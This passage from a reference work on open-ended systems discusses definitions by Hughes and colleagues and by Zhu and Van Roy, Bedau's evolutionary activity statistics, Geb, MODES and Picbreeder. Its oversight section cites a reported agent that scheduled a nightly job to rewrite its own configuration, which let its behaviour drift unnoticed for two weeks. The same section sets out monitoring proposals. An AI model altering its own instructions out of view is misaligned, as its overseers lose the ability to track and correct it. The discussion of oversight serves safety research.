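Real observers watch for a limited time, so Hughes and colleagues add a time horizon, τ. A system is finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions for times before τ, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them however large τ becomes. The finite version has to be relaxed slightly, because the last artifact before τ has no later one to exceed it.

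The time horizon over which a system seems open-ended may depend on the observer's memory. A person who reads Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order keeps finding surprising ones, and knowledge from one helps with others, so the reading seems open-ended. Eventually the reader starts to forget, and a longer reading history stops helping. For example, someone who no longer remembers what a derivative is will find an article on the chain rule harder to follow. If the articles covered only elliptic curve cryptography, the reader would instead stop finding anything new after understanding them all.

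Hughes and colleagues' leading example of an open-ended artificial system is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. It improved by training against itself (self-play). The artifacts are the successive policies from its training. They are novel to expert players because they include winning moves that a professional would be very unlikely to make. They are learnable because people who study AlphaGo's play do better against it, although later policies still beat them.

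Hughes and colleagues judge AlphaGo to be open-ended for human experts. An average player eventually can't learn from its policies because its style becomes too strange to imitate. An oracle that knew the optimal strategy, and judged each policy by its results against that strategy, would never find one novel. If training ever reaches optimal play, the judgment can hold only over a finite horizon, since no stronger policy would remain to be found. Hughes and colleagues base their judgment on how people play against the program and do not report measuring an observer's loss from policy to policy.

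They also call AlphaGo narrow because its policies concern one game with fixed rules, and self-play of this kind cannot by itself produce discoveries that combine knowledge from separate fields. Even within Go, novelty and learnability don't guarantee that a system explores everything. Researchers found strategies that amateurs could learn and that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

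Hughes and colleagues consider language models and other foundation models trained on fixed datasets to be general but not open-ended.

### A random walk passes the test

A random walk can meet both conditions, although the television examples suggest that together they exclude mere randomness (the arithmetic for the random walk is this reference's own).

A walker starts at zero and tosses a fair coin at every step, moving one unit up for heads and one down for tails. The artifact at time *T* is the walker's position after *T* steps. The observer's loss is the square of the distance between the predicted and actual positions.

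Since up and down are equally likely, the observer does best to predict that the walker will be wherever it is now. The error is then the sum of the steps still to come. Each step has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent steps add up, so the expected loss is

E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] = *T* − *t*

| Observer has watched up to | Artifact to predict | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | Position at step 12 | 2 |
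| Step 10 | Position at step 20 | 10 |
| Step 15 | Position at step 20 | 5 |

When the observer predicts from step 10, the loss rises from 2 to 10 as the target moves from step 12 to step 20, and it keeps rising for later targets. The walk is therefore novel. If the observer watches until step 15 before predicting step 20, the loss falls from 10 to 5, so the walk is learnable. Both conditions hold for all values of *t* and *T*, so the walk is infinitely open-ended for this observer, although few people would call it inventive.

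The walk passes because the learnability condition does not distinguish between understanding a system better and being closer to the event. At step 15 the observer has seen the results of five more coin tosses than at step 10, but it uses the same rule and has learned nothing about how the walk works.

A defender of the definition could reply that the observer chose the wrong loss. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, separate uncertainty that learning can reduce from irreducible randomness. They warn that an agent rewarded for prediction error alone will get stuck watching static. Hughes and colleagues expected averaging the loss to remove the effect of irreducible randomness, but also suggested that subtracting an estimate of it may be useful in practice. The walk shows that averaging is not enough even in principle.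 Averaging works for static because the remaining error is the same for every frame, but in the walk that error grows with every step. If the observer knows the coin is fair and subtracts the irreducible part, the loss is zero for every prediction and the walk fails both conditions.

This is a good reply, but it requires the observer to know how much of its error is irreducible. In an unfamiliar system, an undiscovered pattern looks like noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure, epiplexity, of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Pictures with shuffled pixels contain plenty of unpredictable information but no complex features for a model to learn. By this kind of standard, the only structure in the random walk is one simple rule.

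The defender could also have the observer predict each step instead of each position. Each step is an independent coin toss, so all are equally hard to predict and the walk fails the novelty condition, just as static does. But the observer must choose its loss without knowledge of the system, so it could not switch to predicting steps after seeing the walk.

An older idea measures how much the observer improves. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argued that data is interesting to a limited observer only while the observer is still finding better ways to predict or compress it. An observer of the random walk would soon stop improving. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) turns a similar idea into a reward for a system that generates images. A second model acts as the observer and trains briefly on each output, and the reward is the amount by which its loss falls.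 The drawback, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber note, is that the observer must use computation to learn from an artifact before anyone can tell how much progress it allows, while a system that invents must decide beforehand where to direct its effort.

Hughes and colleagues also mention a more practical version of learnability, which lets further watching sometimes fail to reduce the loss, as long as the probability of failure stays below some threshold. They present it as a weaker requirement, but the random walk fails it for any threshold up to one half. In exactly half of all runs, the prediction of the position at step 20 is less accurate when made at step 11 than at step 10, because the step in between led away from where the walker ended up. This version would also exclude worthwhile systems in which each artifact teaches the observer only a little.

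The definition can therefore be repaired, but the repairs depend largely on the choice of loss. Someone who wants to exclude trivial novelty must still specify what is worth predicting, just as the Tokyo categories still need a definition of "interesting".

### Measuring the information needed to improve

Even a well-chosen loss would not show that a system is getting better at anything. Sigaud and colleagues say the main limitation of their own definition is that it does not require an agent's performance to improve. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make the same objection to novelty and learnability, because an agent could keep producing new, learnable policies without acquiring any information that helps it perform better.

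They instead define an open-ended environment, and they develop the definition for bandits. A bandit is a simple learning problem named after slot machines. At each step, an agent chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on the action, unknown facts about the environment and usually random noise. The agent has to learn which actions give high rewards.

Zhu and Van Roy ask how much an agent must know about the environment to earn a given reward on average. They call the answer the *bit-equivalent* of that reward. If θ stands for the unknown facts and *A* for the chosen action, the bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is

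*B*<sub>ρ</sub> = the smallest possible I(θ; *A*) among all ways of choosing *A* that earn at least ρ on average

Here I(θ; *A*) is the mutual information between the facts and the action, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If an agent chooses blindly, the mutual information is zero because its action does not depend on the facts. Any reward that an agent can earn by choosing blindly therefore has a bit-equivalent of zero, however large the reward is.

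An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow at least in proportion to the number of steps, *T*. The agent must keep earning rewards that require more and more knowledge.

A fixed set of actions makes this impossible. With 8 actions, for example, specifying one takes at most three yes-or-no answers, or 3 bits. Zhu and Van Roy use natural logarithms and so measure information in nats, which makes the limit log 8, or about 2.08 nats. Achieving a given reward never requires more information than specifying the best action, so the bit-equivalent never exceeds this limit, however long the agent learns.

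The limit applies even if the agent learns an unlimited amount. Suppose each action's payoff is an unknown real number, observed without noise. Trying an action once reveals every digit of its payoff, which is infinitely many bits, but almost none of those digits help the agent choose among 8 actions. The bit-equivalent measures only the information required for a reward, so it excludes accurate but useless knowledge.

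Having infinitely many actions is not enough either. If their average payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, an agent can try at most *T* of them in *T* steps, and identifying the best of those takes at most log *T* nats of information, or about 13.8 nats after a million steps. This amount can keep rising, but far too slowly to count as open-ended.

Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment called the *insatiable linear bandit* and prove that it is open-ended. It works like an endless row of switches. At each step the agent chooses a finite number of switches to turn on. Each switch has a fixed but unknown value drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus noise.

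Only about 16 percent of the switches have positive values, so turning on unfamiliar ones loses reward on average. An agent that knows a switch's value can leave it off if the value is negative, so each known switch adds about 0.083 to the reward on average. It takes around twelve known switches to raise the expected reward by one unit, and there are always more to learn about. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats of information. An agent whose expected reward keeps growing in proportion to time therefore meets their definition.

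Finding such an agent takes some care. In Thompson sampling, a standard method, the agent draws a plausible set of values from its current beliefs and acts as though they were correct. Infinitely many untested switches will look good in any draw, so the agent would try to turn them all on, which the rules forbid. Considering only the first *M* switches avoids this problem but limits the agent's bit-equivalent to *M* log 2.

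In the method that works, the agent learns in periods that double in length, and the limit on the number of switches it considers grows in proportion to the length of the period. Its total reward then grows with the square of time, and its average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time. Zhu and Van Roy prove that no agent can achieve a faster rate of growth in this environment.

The bit-equivalent answers their objection about useful information, but it can increase with little improvement in performance. One variant of the insatiable bandit counts as open-ended even though expected reward approaches a ceiling of 1. By their lower bound, an expected reward of 0.99 requires at least 7.8 nats, and 0.999 at least 12.4. The agent must keep learning, but it soon gains almost no additional reward.

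The definition also doesn't measure how deep the novelty is. Every switch in the row is the same kind of thing with one number attached, so discovering another good switch is only variation in the scheme of Banzhaf and colleagues. Someone who refuses to call a random walk inventive could reasonably deny that an agent working its way along this row is inventive either.

Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that their definition covers only bandits, which leaves out environments that change or in which actions have lasting consequences. Their successful agent also needs its designers to provide the schedule for expanding its search. The definition still depends partly on an observer, because someone has to choose the reward and the calculation starts from a probability distribution that represents what the agent's designer doesn't know about the environment.

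### Oversight by people who can no longer follow

Hughes and colleagues conclude that people can guide a system responsibly only if they understand, at least in part, why its new artifacts matter. As the artifacts become more complex, studying more of them may eventually stop improving people's understanding. The system is then no longer learnable, and so no longer open-ended, for those people, though it might still be for an observer with a better memory. An artificial superhuman intelligence could still judge itself open-ended after people could no longer learn from its artifacts.

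They conclude that any open-ended system worth building must be able to help human observers understand its discoveries. Explaining them would then help make the system useful and also serve as a safety measure. They suggest automated interpretability, which uses AI to help explain how other AI systems work, and systems designed from the start to teach the people who oversee them.

This gives developers a good reason to make artifacts understandable, but the definition does not protect anyone, because a system that people can no longer follow loses the label "open-ended" and may keep acting exactly as before. An observer can also get better at predicting a system without understanding it. The observer of the random walk does so after every step, so a falling loss would not be enough to show that overseers understand what they are approving.

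Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt the definition of Hughes and colleagues and focus on the novelty condition. If a higher loss means the observer considered an artifact less likely, then at any time there will be future artifacts the observer considers less likely still. They conclude that unpredictability is part of what open-endedness means, so better engineering cannot remove it. Learnability helps overseers catch up as they see more artifacts, but it does not let them foresee everything at the start.

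Approving one artifact as safe therefore tells an observer little about later ones. Sheth and colleagues describe an observer who estimates the harm that future artifacts might do and approves those whose expected harm is below a threshold. One artifact may pass while a later one exceeds the threshold. They cite a report about an agent built on the OpenClaw platform that scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. Its behaviour drifted for two weeks before anyone noticed. They present such agents as precursors to fully open-ended systems, which are not yet in wide use.

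Unpredictable artifacts are not necessarily harmful, as the random walk again shows. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their argument about alignment with human values, which needs a measure of alignment in addition to novelty and learnability. Their argument gives stronger support for repeated checks than for predicting that a particular system will become dangerous.

Sheth and colleagues conclude that safety work must come before deployment and continue for as long as the system runs. People would monitor artifacts and decide which ones the system may build on. Because people cannot inspect everything, simple automated monitors would screen all the output and pass doubtful cases to more capable reviewers. The monitors would have to adapt as the artifacts changed. Sheth and colleagues also propose budgets that limit how complex artifacts may become or how much they may change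 from one to the next. Such limits would reduce novelty somewhat, but give people time to learn from each artifact before the next arrives.

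## Measuring whether an evolving system keeps innovating

The definition of Hughes and colleagues requires scoring an observer's predictions, which is hard to do for a population of simulated organisms. In the early 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard had proposed a simpler measure based on how long the parts of an evolving system last. Descendants tend to keep a new gene that helps its bearers, while a useless gene usually disappears or survives only by luck. A system that keeps innovating should therefore keep producing new parts that last longer than luck would explain.

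### Counting how long components persist

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, set out this method, known as evolutionary activity statistics, in a form that works for both software and fossils. Researchers first choose which components to track. These might be genes, whole genotypes or taxonomic families, which are groups of related species. Each component gets a counter, which goes up by 1 for every time step in which the component exists. The value of the counter is the component's activity:

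*a<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) = the number of time steps up to *t* in which component *i* has existed, or 0 if it does not exist at *t*

Four statistics follow from the counters:

- *Diversity*, *D*(*t*), is the number of components that exist at time *t*.
- *Total activity*, *A*<sub>cum</sub>(*t*) = Σ *a<sub>i</sub>*(*t*), is the sum of all the counters.
- *Mean activity* is total activity divided by diversity, *A*<sub>cum</sub>(*t*) / *D*(*t*).
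- *New activity*, *A*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) = (1 / *D*(*t*)) Σ *a<sub>i</sub>*(*t*), includes in its sum only the components whose activity lies between two limits, *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub>.

The lower limit excludes components that have not yet lasted long enough to show they are useful, and the upper limit excludes old successes.

Suppose a system contains four genes over six time steps, and the limits for new activity are 3 and 4. A dash means the gene does not exist at that step.

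| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Gene B | 1 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Gene C | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Gene D | – | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Diversity | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total activity | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Mean activity | 1 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 4.67 |
| New activity | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 1 |

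Gene B disappears after step 2 and its activity no longer counts toward the total, so the total does not rise at step 3 even though A and C each gain 1. At step 4, A and C both lie within the limits, so new activity is (4 + 3) / 3, or 2.33.

If no gene appeared or disappeared after step 6, total activity would keep rising by 3 at every step, but new activity would be zero from step 8. Rising total activity can therefore come from old genes that stay in place. Conversely, a system that loses useful genes as fast as it gains them has positive new activity, but its total activity stays flat. Bedau and colleagues therefore call a system's evolution unbounded only if total activity keeps rising and new activity stays positive.

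### Subtracting what chance would produce

To estimate how much activity arises by chance, researchers run a neutral shadow alongside the real system. The shadow is a population of placeholders that have genotypes but no behaviour. Whenever an organism is born in the real run, a random shadow member reproduces, and whenever one dies, a random shadow member dies too. Mutations occur at the same rate in both. Because the program picks at random which shadow members reproduce and die, no genotype in the shadow can spread or survive by being useful.

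Researchers subtract the shadow's activity from the real run's and also use the shadow to set the limits for new activity. Low counter values make up a larger share of the counts in the shadow than in the real run, while high values make up a smaller share. Researchers set the limits just below and just above the value whose share is the same in both. In one run of five million steps, that value was about 210,000, and Bedau and colleagues set the limits at 170,000 and 250,000.

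They then sorted systems into three classes by their long-term trends:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| Bounded adaptive activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| Unbounded adaptive activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

In the third class, total activity grows without limit because the number of components does. Formally, a statistic is "unbounded" only if the highest value it has reached keeps growing at least roughly in proportion to time, so diversity that grew forever, but only as the logarithm of time, would count as bounded.

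### Artificial models and the fossil record

*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) applied an early version of these statistics to the fossil record and two artificial systems: Evita, whose self-copying programs resemble Tierra's, and Bugs, a population of agents on a grid. Cumulative activity trended upward in the fossil record but not in either artificial system.

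The 1998 study used Echo, which John Holland had built to show how natural selection could create complex structures. Echo's agents gather resources, fight, trade and mate. Each has tags visible to other agents and conditions hidden from them, and two agents interact when one's condition matches the other's tag. An agent can reproduce once it has enough resources to copy its chromosome. Its success therefore depends on which other agents are present. Bedau and colleagues considered Echo an especially promising candidate for complex adaptive evolution.

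Experiments with Echo varied the mutation rate, the probability of interaction and a "metabolic tax" on each agent's resources. With almost no mutation, a single genotype filled the population. Its counter rose by 1 at every step, so the raw mean activity grew without limit, but it grew equally in the shadow, leaving a difference of zero. When mutation was close to its maximum, nearly every child had a new genotype and no genotype had time to prove useful. Echo showed adaptive activity at intermediate mutation rates when interactions were frequent and the tax was fairly high. Even then, diversity stayed bounded, so no run reached the third class.

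Bedau and colleagues measured the biosphere using two lists of fossil families that begin with the Cambrian. Benton's list covers 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life, and Sepkoski's covers 3,358 families of marine animals. In both, diversity rose over the long term despite several mass extinctions, new activity stayed positive, and mean activity stayed bounded. They therefore put the biosphere in the third class.

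The fossil record has no shadow, but Bedau and colleagues argued that it didn't need one because a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving any fossils. That is reasonable, but the classification depends on rising diversity, the statistic most exposed to a known bias. Palaeontologists have more fossils from recent periods than from older ones, so recent periods look more diverse. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged this "pull of the present" and left it to later work.

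The comparison also sets taxonomic families against single genotypes, and the researchers themselves say that the same system can fall into different classes depending on the level at which they track it. The result is therefore stronger evidence about Echo, where the shadow provides a proper control, than about how far Echo is from life.

Bedau and colleagues suspected that no existing artificial system belonged in the third class, and they ranked building one among the field's highest priorities.

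### How Geb passed the test

In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006), Channon described Geb, the first artificial system to pass the test. Geb is a 20-by-20 grid that wraps around at the edges, with room for one agent in each square. Every agent has a small neural network that controls five actions: mating with the agent in front, killing it, turning left, turning right and moving forward. The network's inputs are the outputs of nearby agents' networks. Geb has no fitness function. An agent leaves descendants if it mates before another agent kills it, so all selection comes from what the agents do to one another.

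An agent's genome is a string of bits that encodes rules for growing the network. Each rule replaces one neuron with up to two others and specifies the links between them. At the start of a run, every genome is a single bit. When two agents mate, the program joins part of one genome to part of the other and shifts the second cut by one position, so genomes can gradually grow longer.

In every run, the first dominant species was made up of agents that turned in circles while trying to fight and mate. Each used its neighbours' output signals to keep itself active. Other agents, which Channon called "rebels", then evolved inputs that matched these signals, so they could turn towards a circling agent and attack it or mate with it. Most of the rebels' networks were too complicated for him to explain, and he could say little about later species except that they differed from earlier ones.

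Channon therefore turned to activity statistics. He used the growth rules that agents actually followed as components, since these are roughly equivalent to active genes. In a typical run of six million time steps, with more than 580 million births, total and mean activity rose much faster than in the shadow, and new activity stayed positive. Diversity was bounded because a network of at most 20 neurons and a population of at most 400 agents allow few active genes. Bedau and colleagues had pointed out that total activity could also grow without limit if mean activity did and diversity stayed bounded, but they had never seen this happen. Channon added this combination to the third class and placed Geb in it.

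### Resetting the shadow

After his system passed the test, Channon looked for faults in the test itself. A shadow starts out identical to the real population, but the two diverge over millions of steps. Eventually the shadow measures the effect of chance on a set of genes quite different from the real population's.

He also found that the mean can keep rising just because one gene persists. In a system with ten genes, where one persists forever and the other nine are replaced by new ones every 100 steps, the mean activity after a million steps is more than 100,000. The median never exceeds 100, so Channon decided to require unbounded growth in the median. When he calculated the median for the original runs, it rose in the shadow as well as in the real population, so he could draw no firm conclusion.

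His solution was to reset the shadow. Every 1,000 steps, the program records which genes exist in each population and then replaces the shadow with a fresh copy of the real one. At each record, a gene's normalised activity changes by

Δ<sup>N</sup> = Δ<sup>R</sup> − Δ<sup>S</sup>

where Δ<sup>R</sup> is 1 if the gene exists in the real run and 0 if it does not, and Δ<sup>S</sup> is the same for the shadow. A gene gains 1 if it survived real selection but not random selection, and loses 1 in the opposite case. If it survived both, its count stays the same, since luck alone would have preserved it.

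A useless gene's count is equally likely to rise or fall, so it drifts around zero. The lowest count in a run shows roughly how far chance alone can move a count in either direction. In twenty new runs, no count fell as low as −30, so Channon treated a gene as adaptive once its count reached +30. In a typical run of more than eight million steps, normalised median activity kept rising and new activity stayed positive, so Geb passed the stricter test too.

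Five of the twenty runs did not behave this way. In three, the population nearly died out, and in two, the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon blamed the small population, which can support only one or two species at a time, and expected the problem to disappear in a larger world. Until someone shows that, these runs count against the claim that Geb keeps innovating by itself.

### Whether the test is too easy

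Some researchers have tried to pass the test with systems that are not considered open-ended. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), Maley built a series of toy models and reported that the last of them achieved unbounded activity. Maley found this result underwhelming and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics measure. Channon rejected the claim of unbounded activity because one of the two models in question had less new activity than its shadow, the other had lower mean activity than its shadow, and Maley had examined both only during their early growth.

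Stout and Spector made a more systematic attempt in 2005. They tried populations that evolved under random drift alone, under a fixed fitness function, and under a fitness function that changed at regular intervals. None reached the unbounded class. With simple fitness functions, they found that changing the goal kept innovation going but made earlier innovations useless, so activity did not accumulate. They thought Channon's normalisation was particularly important in preventing false passes.

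*The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) raises an objection that is harder to answer. Selection often preserves a useful gene unchanged, which biologists call stabilising selection. Such a gene survives better than chance would predict, so it gains activity for as long as it survives. If just over half of a system's genes are like this, the median activity rises forever, whatever happens to the rest.

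This objection applies to Geb, whose diversity is bounded and whose classification depends on the median. Channon noted that many of Geb's genes keep gaining activity, and compared them to the genes that humans share with mice, flies and plants. Positive new activity shows that other useful genes kept arriving, but systems in the bounded class have it too. The statistics don't show whether Geb's later innovations build on earlier ones or only replace one another around a stable core.

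### Giving Geb more room

To find out whether Geb's agents become more elaborate, Channon's 2019 paper *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* measured each agent's complexity, defined as the number of different genes involved in growing its neural network. Channon varied two limits on Geb, the length of the world (from 10 to 80 squares) and the maximum number of neurons (from 20 to 160), and ran each of the sixteen combinations twenty times.

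The complexity of the most complex agent appeared to level off when he raised only one limit. It kept increasing across the whole range he tested when he raised both together, as Ackley's criterion of indefinite scalability requires.

However, the increase was only logarithmic, with each doubling of both limits adding about 1.9 genes. The last row of the table below comes from a thought experiment that Channon published later, and the formula he used there also gives the other values.

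| World length | Maximum population | Maximum neurons per agent | Active genes in the most complex agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 40 | 12.0 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 80 | 13.9 |
| 80 | 6,400 | 160 | 15.8 |
| 80 million | 6.4 quadrillion | 160 million | 53 |

If the trend held that far, a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents would produce agents with about 53 active genes. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Packard and colleagues described a much higher standard for open-ended systems, in which the complexity a world can hold grows in proportion to its size in space and time.

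Life on Earth may not meet that standard for individual organisms either. Channon pointed out that Earth has an estimated 4 to 6 × 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria and other prokaryotes, far more than the population in his thought experiment, so Geb's scaling does not necessarily differ from life's. In practice, though, nobody can run a simulation of that size.

The 1998 classification defines "unbounded" by what happens as time goes to infinity, so no finite run can establish that a system is unbounded. Channon therefore recommends stating how far the evidence for each trend extends. For Geb, the evidence covers median activity up to about eight million time steps and complexity up to 6,400 agents with 160 neurons each.

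### Channon's five-step procedure

Channon later combined these methods into a single test. Channon, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024), covers the Tokyo category of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. The steps are:

1. Calculate the basic activity statistics without a shadow. If total activity is bounded, the system fails and the test ends.
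2. Build a shadow, reset it after every record and calculate the normalised activity of each component.
3. Check whether new activity stays positive while total and median normalised activity keep growing.
4. Raise the system's physical limits, such as memory or population size, and check whether diversity and complexity reach a higher ceiling each time.
5. Measure how fast the ceiling rises as the limits increase.

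Doing the steps in this order saves work because most systems fail the first one, before anyone has to build a shadow. The procedure also gives "interesting" a measurable definition. A new kind of entity is interesting if it contains a new component whose normalised activity has passed the threshold for usefulness, which excludes novelty that gives its bearer no advantage.

In 2024 Channon listed only the biosphere, Geb and an ecosystem simulation by Pichler as having shown unbounded total activity. Among artificial systems that run without continuing human input, only Geb had also passed the third step, and nobody had evaluated any other system at the fourth.

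Two more candidates have since appeared. Genelife extends Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, by giving each live cell a genome that determines its local rules. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) report in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* that new activity remained positive in several versions of Genelife, which is one of the conditions in the third step. The other candidate, the Tree of Life Simulation, models populations of agents that split into species. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied the first three steps to it, using the agents' genes as components. They found that its total activity can grow without bound, and they describe the overall result as a partial pass.

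Another weakness of Geb as the field's main example is that its networks soon become so complicated that nobody can identify the innovations. Channon considers this a serious gap, because observers cannot check whether high scores correspond to anything worth having. He wants a system that passes the statistical test and also produces a long sequence of new behaviours that people can see. Bedau argued in 2024 that research on open-ended evolution has too few agreed examples, and proposed running several measures on the same set of models to find out which models and measures should serve as those examples.

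### The MODES toolbox

Dolson and colleagues wanted measures that were easier to apply. To build a shadow, a programmer has to find every event in which selection acts and replace it with a random choice, which is difficult in many systems. A pass-or-fail test also gives little information about a system that falls well short of passing. Dolson and colleagues regard open-endedness as a continuum, and they designed the MODES toolbox (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems) to show whether a change to a system makes it more open-ended.

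MODES replaces the shadow with a persistence filter. The program records the population's family tree and waits a set number of generations. It then counts only components whose lineages still have living descendants. Most harmful or useless mutants die out during the wait, so they do not affect the results.

Channon objects that useless components can also persist, and that the purpose of a shadow is to identify them. Nothing in a shadow population is useful, yet every member has ancestors in every earlier generation, so some lineages always pass the filter. Waiting longer reduces the number of survivors but does not show that they survived because they were useful. The filter removes short-lived noise with little computation, but researchers who need to show that novelty is adaptive still need another control.

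The toolbox applies four measures to the components that remain:

- *Change* is the number of components that differ from those at the previous measurement.
- *Novelty* is the number of components that have never appeared before.
- *Complexity* is the information content of the most complex component.
- *Ecology* is the diversity of the components that coexist.

A population that alternated between two old genotypes would show change but no novelty. Dolson and colleagues treat change as a precondition for novelty, and novelty as a precondition for lasting growth in complexity or diversity.

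The change measure is also their answer to the problem of stabilising selection. A gene that selection preserves unaltered adds to cumulative activity at every step but adds nothing to the change measure. However, change cannot usefully be classified as bounded or unbounded, so the measure can be used to compare systems but not to classify one as open-ended.

Dolson and colleagues tried the measures on two systems, Avida and the NK landscape. The NK landscape is a standard artificial problem in which a genome has *N* sites and each site's contribution to fitness depends on *K* others. The results agreed with what researchers already knew about both systems. This is a sensible first check, but it covers only systems whose behaviour was already well understood.

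Lisa Soros had already used a preliminary version of the toolbox for the kind of experiment it is meant to support. In her artificial world Chromaria, coloured creatures must find a place that matches their colours before they can reproduce. In separate controls, she removed three conditions that she thought open-ended evolution requires, and found strong evidence that change and novelty depend on all three.

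Researchers disagree about how widely MODES can be used. Its designers argue that it could apply even to a laboratory experiment in which twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have evolved for more than 60,000 generations, though they concede that complexity would be harder to measure there. López-Díaz and colleagues reply that the toolbox suits only certain systems and that some of its measures make sense only in Avida. Soros's Chromaria study gives both sides some support, because she obtained useful results but had to devise her own versions of the measures. For example, she identified species by their colour patterns and judged complexity by the size of the networks that generate those patterns.

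### Innovations that nobody listed in advance

Activity statistics and MODES cover only components that researchers have specified in advance, so someone who tracks genes will not directly see a new kind of entity made up of many organisms. ANNECS, which counts the new problems that a learning system has created and solved, likewise requires researchers to decide first what a problem is.

Bedau and colleagues recognised this weakness in 1998 and called it the "emergence" problem. They thought it might matter little in practice, because a large innovation at one level usually leaves traces at others. When multicellular life began, for example, statistics on individual cell types would have shown a marked burst of activity. They saw no such burst in Echo and took this as a sign that it had no higher-level innovation. The argument is plausible for large innovations, but an observer could not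 tell from a burst of activity among cells that a new kind of individual had appeared.

Taylor and colleagues report that Ackley raised a stronger version of the objection at the York workshop. He argued that researchers who choose the components in advance will be unable to detect major transitions, which he considers the most important part of open-ended evolution. He proposed that they instead simulate something like physics and chemistry and use a statistical method to find the components. The method would search for elements whose positions are almost perfectly correlated, follow them over time and repeat the search at larger scales. Taylor and colleagues describe this as a challenge for future research.

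The score that López-Díaz and colleagues introduced in late 2025 rewards movement between several long-lasting cycles. It is calculated only from the sequence of states a system passes through, without reference to the system's components. A system scores zero if it settles into one repeating cycle or if it produces endless new states without ever returning to any. The score can be calculated for any model with discrete states, and López-Díaz and colleagues also tried it on cellular automata and published models of gene regulation. Researchers still have to decide which variables make up a state, and the score does not show whether any of the cycles benefits the organism.

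Work on the artificial chemistry Stringmol suggests that a fixed set of measures may never be enough. Simon Hickinbotham helped develop a general measure of non-neutral activity, which summarises a system's evolution in a single number. He used it to guide improvements to Tierra and Stringmol. In 2024, he and Susan Stepney studied a version of Stringmol in which the molecules have positions in space. Parasites evolved, and the other molecules evolved a range of innovative ways to counter them.

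According to Channon and colleagues, Stepney and Hickinbotham began with general measures, chiefly the non-neutral activity score, and then devised new ones to analyse particular innovations. They argue that any study of open-endedness will have to do the same. If a system keeps producing new kinds of things, researchers will have to keep inventing ways to measure them.

The definition of Hughes and colleagues implies a more optimistic answer, because their observer needs no list of components. If it tries to predict the whole state of the system, a new defence against parasites can register as a failed prediction even if nobody had imagined such a defence, and the same loss can be used for the entire run. This would help researchers detect that something unexpected had happened, but not whether it was a defence, a new parasite or a harmless rearrangement of symbols. To find that out, they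 would still have to examine the molecules, as Stepney and Hickinbotham did.

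## Selecting without a fixed goal

Activity statistics and MODES can show that a system has stopped innovating, but not why. One possible cause is how the system selects the artifacts that produce the next variants. Most evolutionary algorithms select for progress towards a fixed objective. Such a search tends to end either when it reaches the objective and no further change can raise the score, or when it gets stuck at a local optimum first because selection discards the variants that might have led to better ones.

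### The stepping-stone argument

Lehman and Stanley blamed the second outcome on the assumption that candidates become steadily more like the goal as they approach it. A stepping stone is an artifact that turns out to be necessary for a later one nobody was aiming at, and the two may look nothing alike. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, they must first push their fingers further in, which a score for progress would penalise.

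An objective is deceptive if pursuing it leads a search away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley argued that ambitious goals are especially likely to be deceptive, because people know less about the steps that lead to them. A researcher can guide a search through a series of easier objectives, but must work out those objectives beforehand.

Lehman and Stanley also cited biologists, including Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch, who doubt that natural selection is the main reason complexity has grown. On this view, strong selection can hold complexity back by removing every departure from a locally good design. Lehman and Stanley acknowledged that this view is controversial in biology, but their point about search doesn't depend on it. A deceptive objective can trap an algorithm regardless of how complexity arose in nature.

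### Picbreeder

Much of the evidence for the argument comes from Picbreeder (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011), a website where visitors breed images. A small network of mathematical functions draws each image by calculating each pixel's shade from its coordinates. The visitor picks appealing images from a set, and the program varies their networks to produce the next set. Mutations can add parts to a network, so the images can become more intricate. Visitors publish the results they like, and anyone can continue breeding from a published image. The site as a whole has no goal, although individual visitors may have their own.

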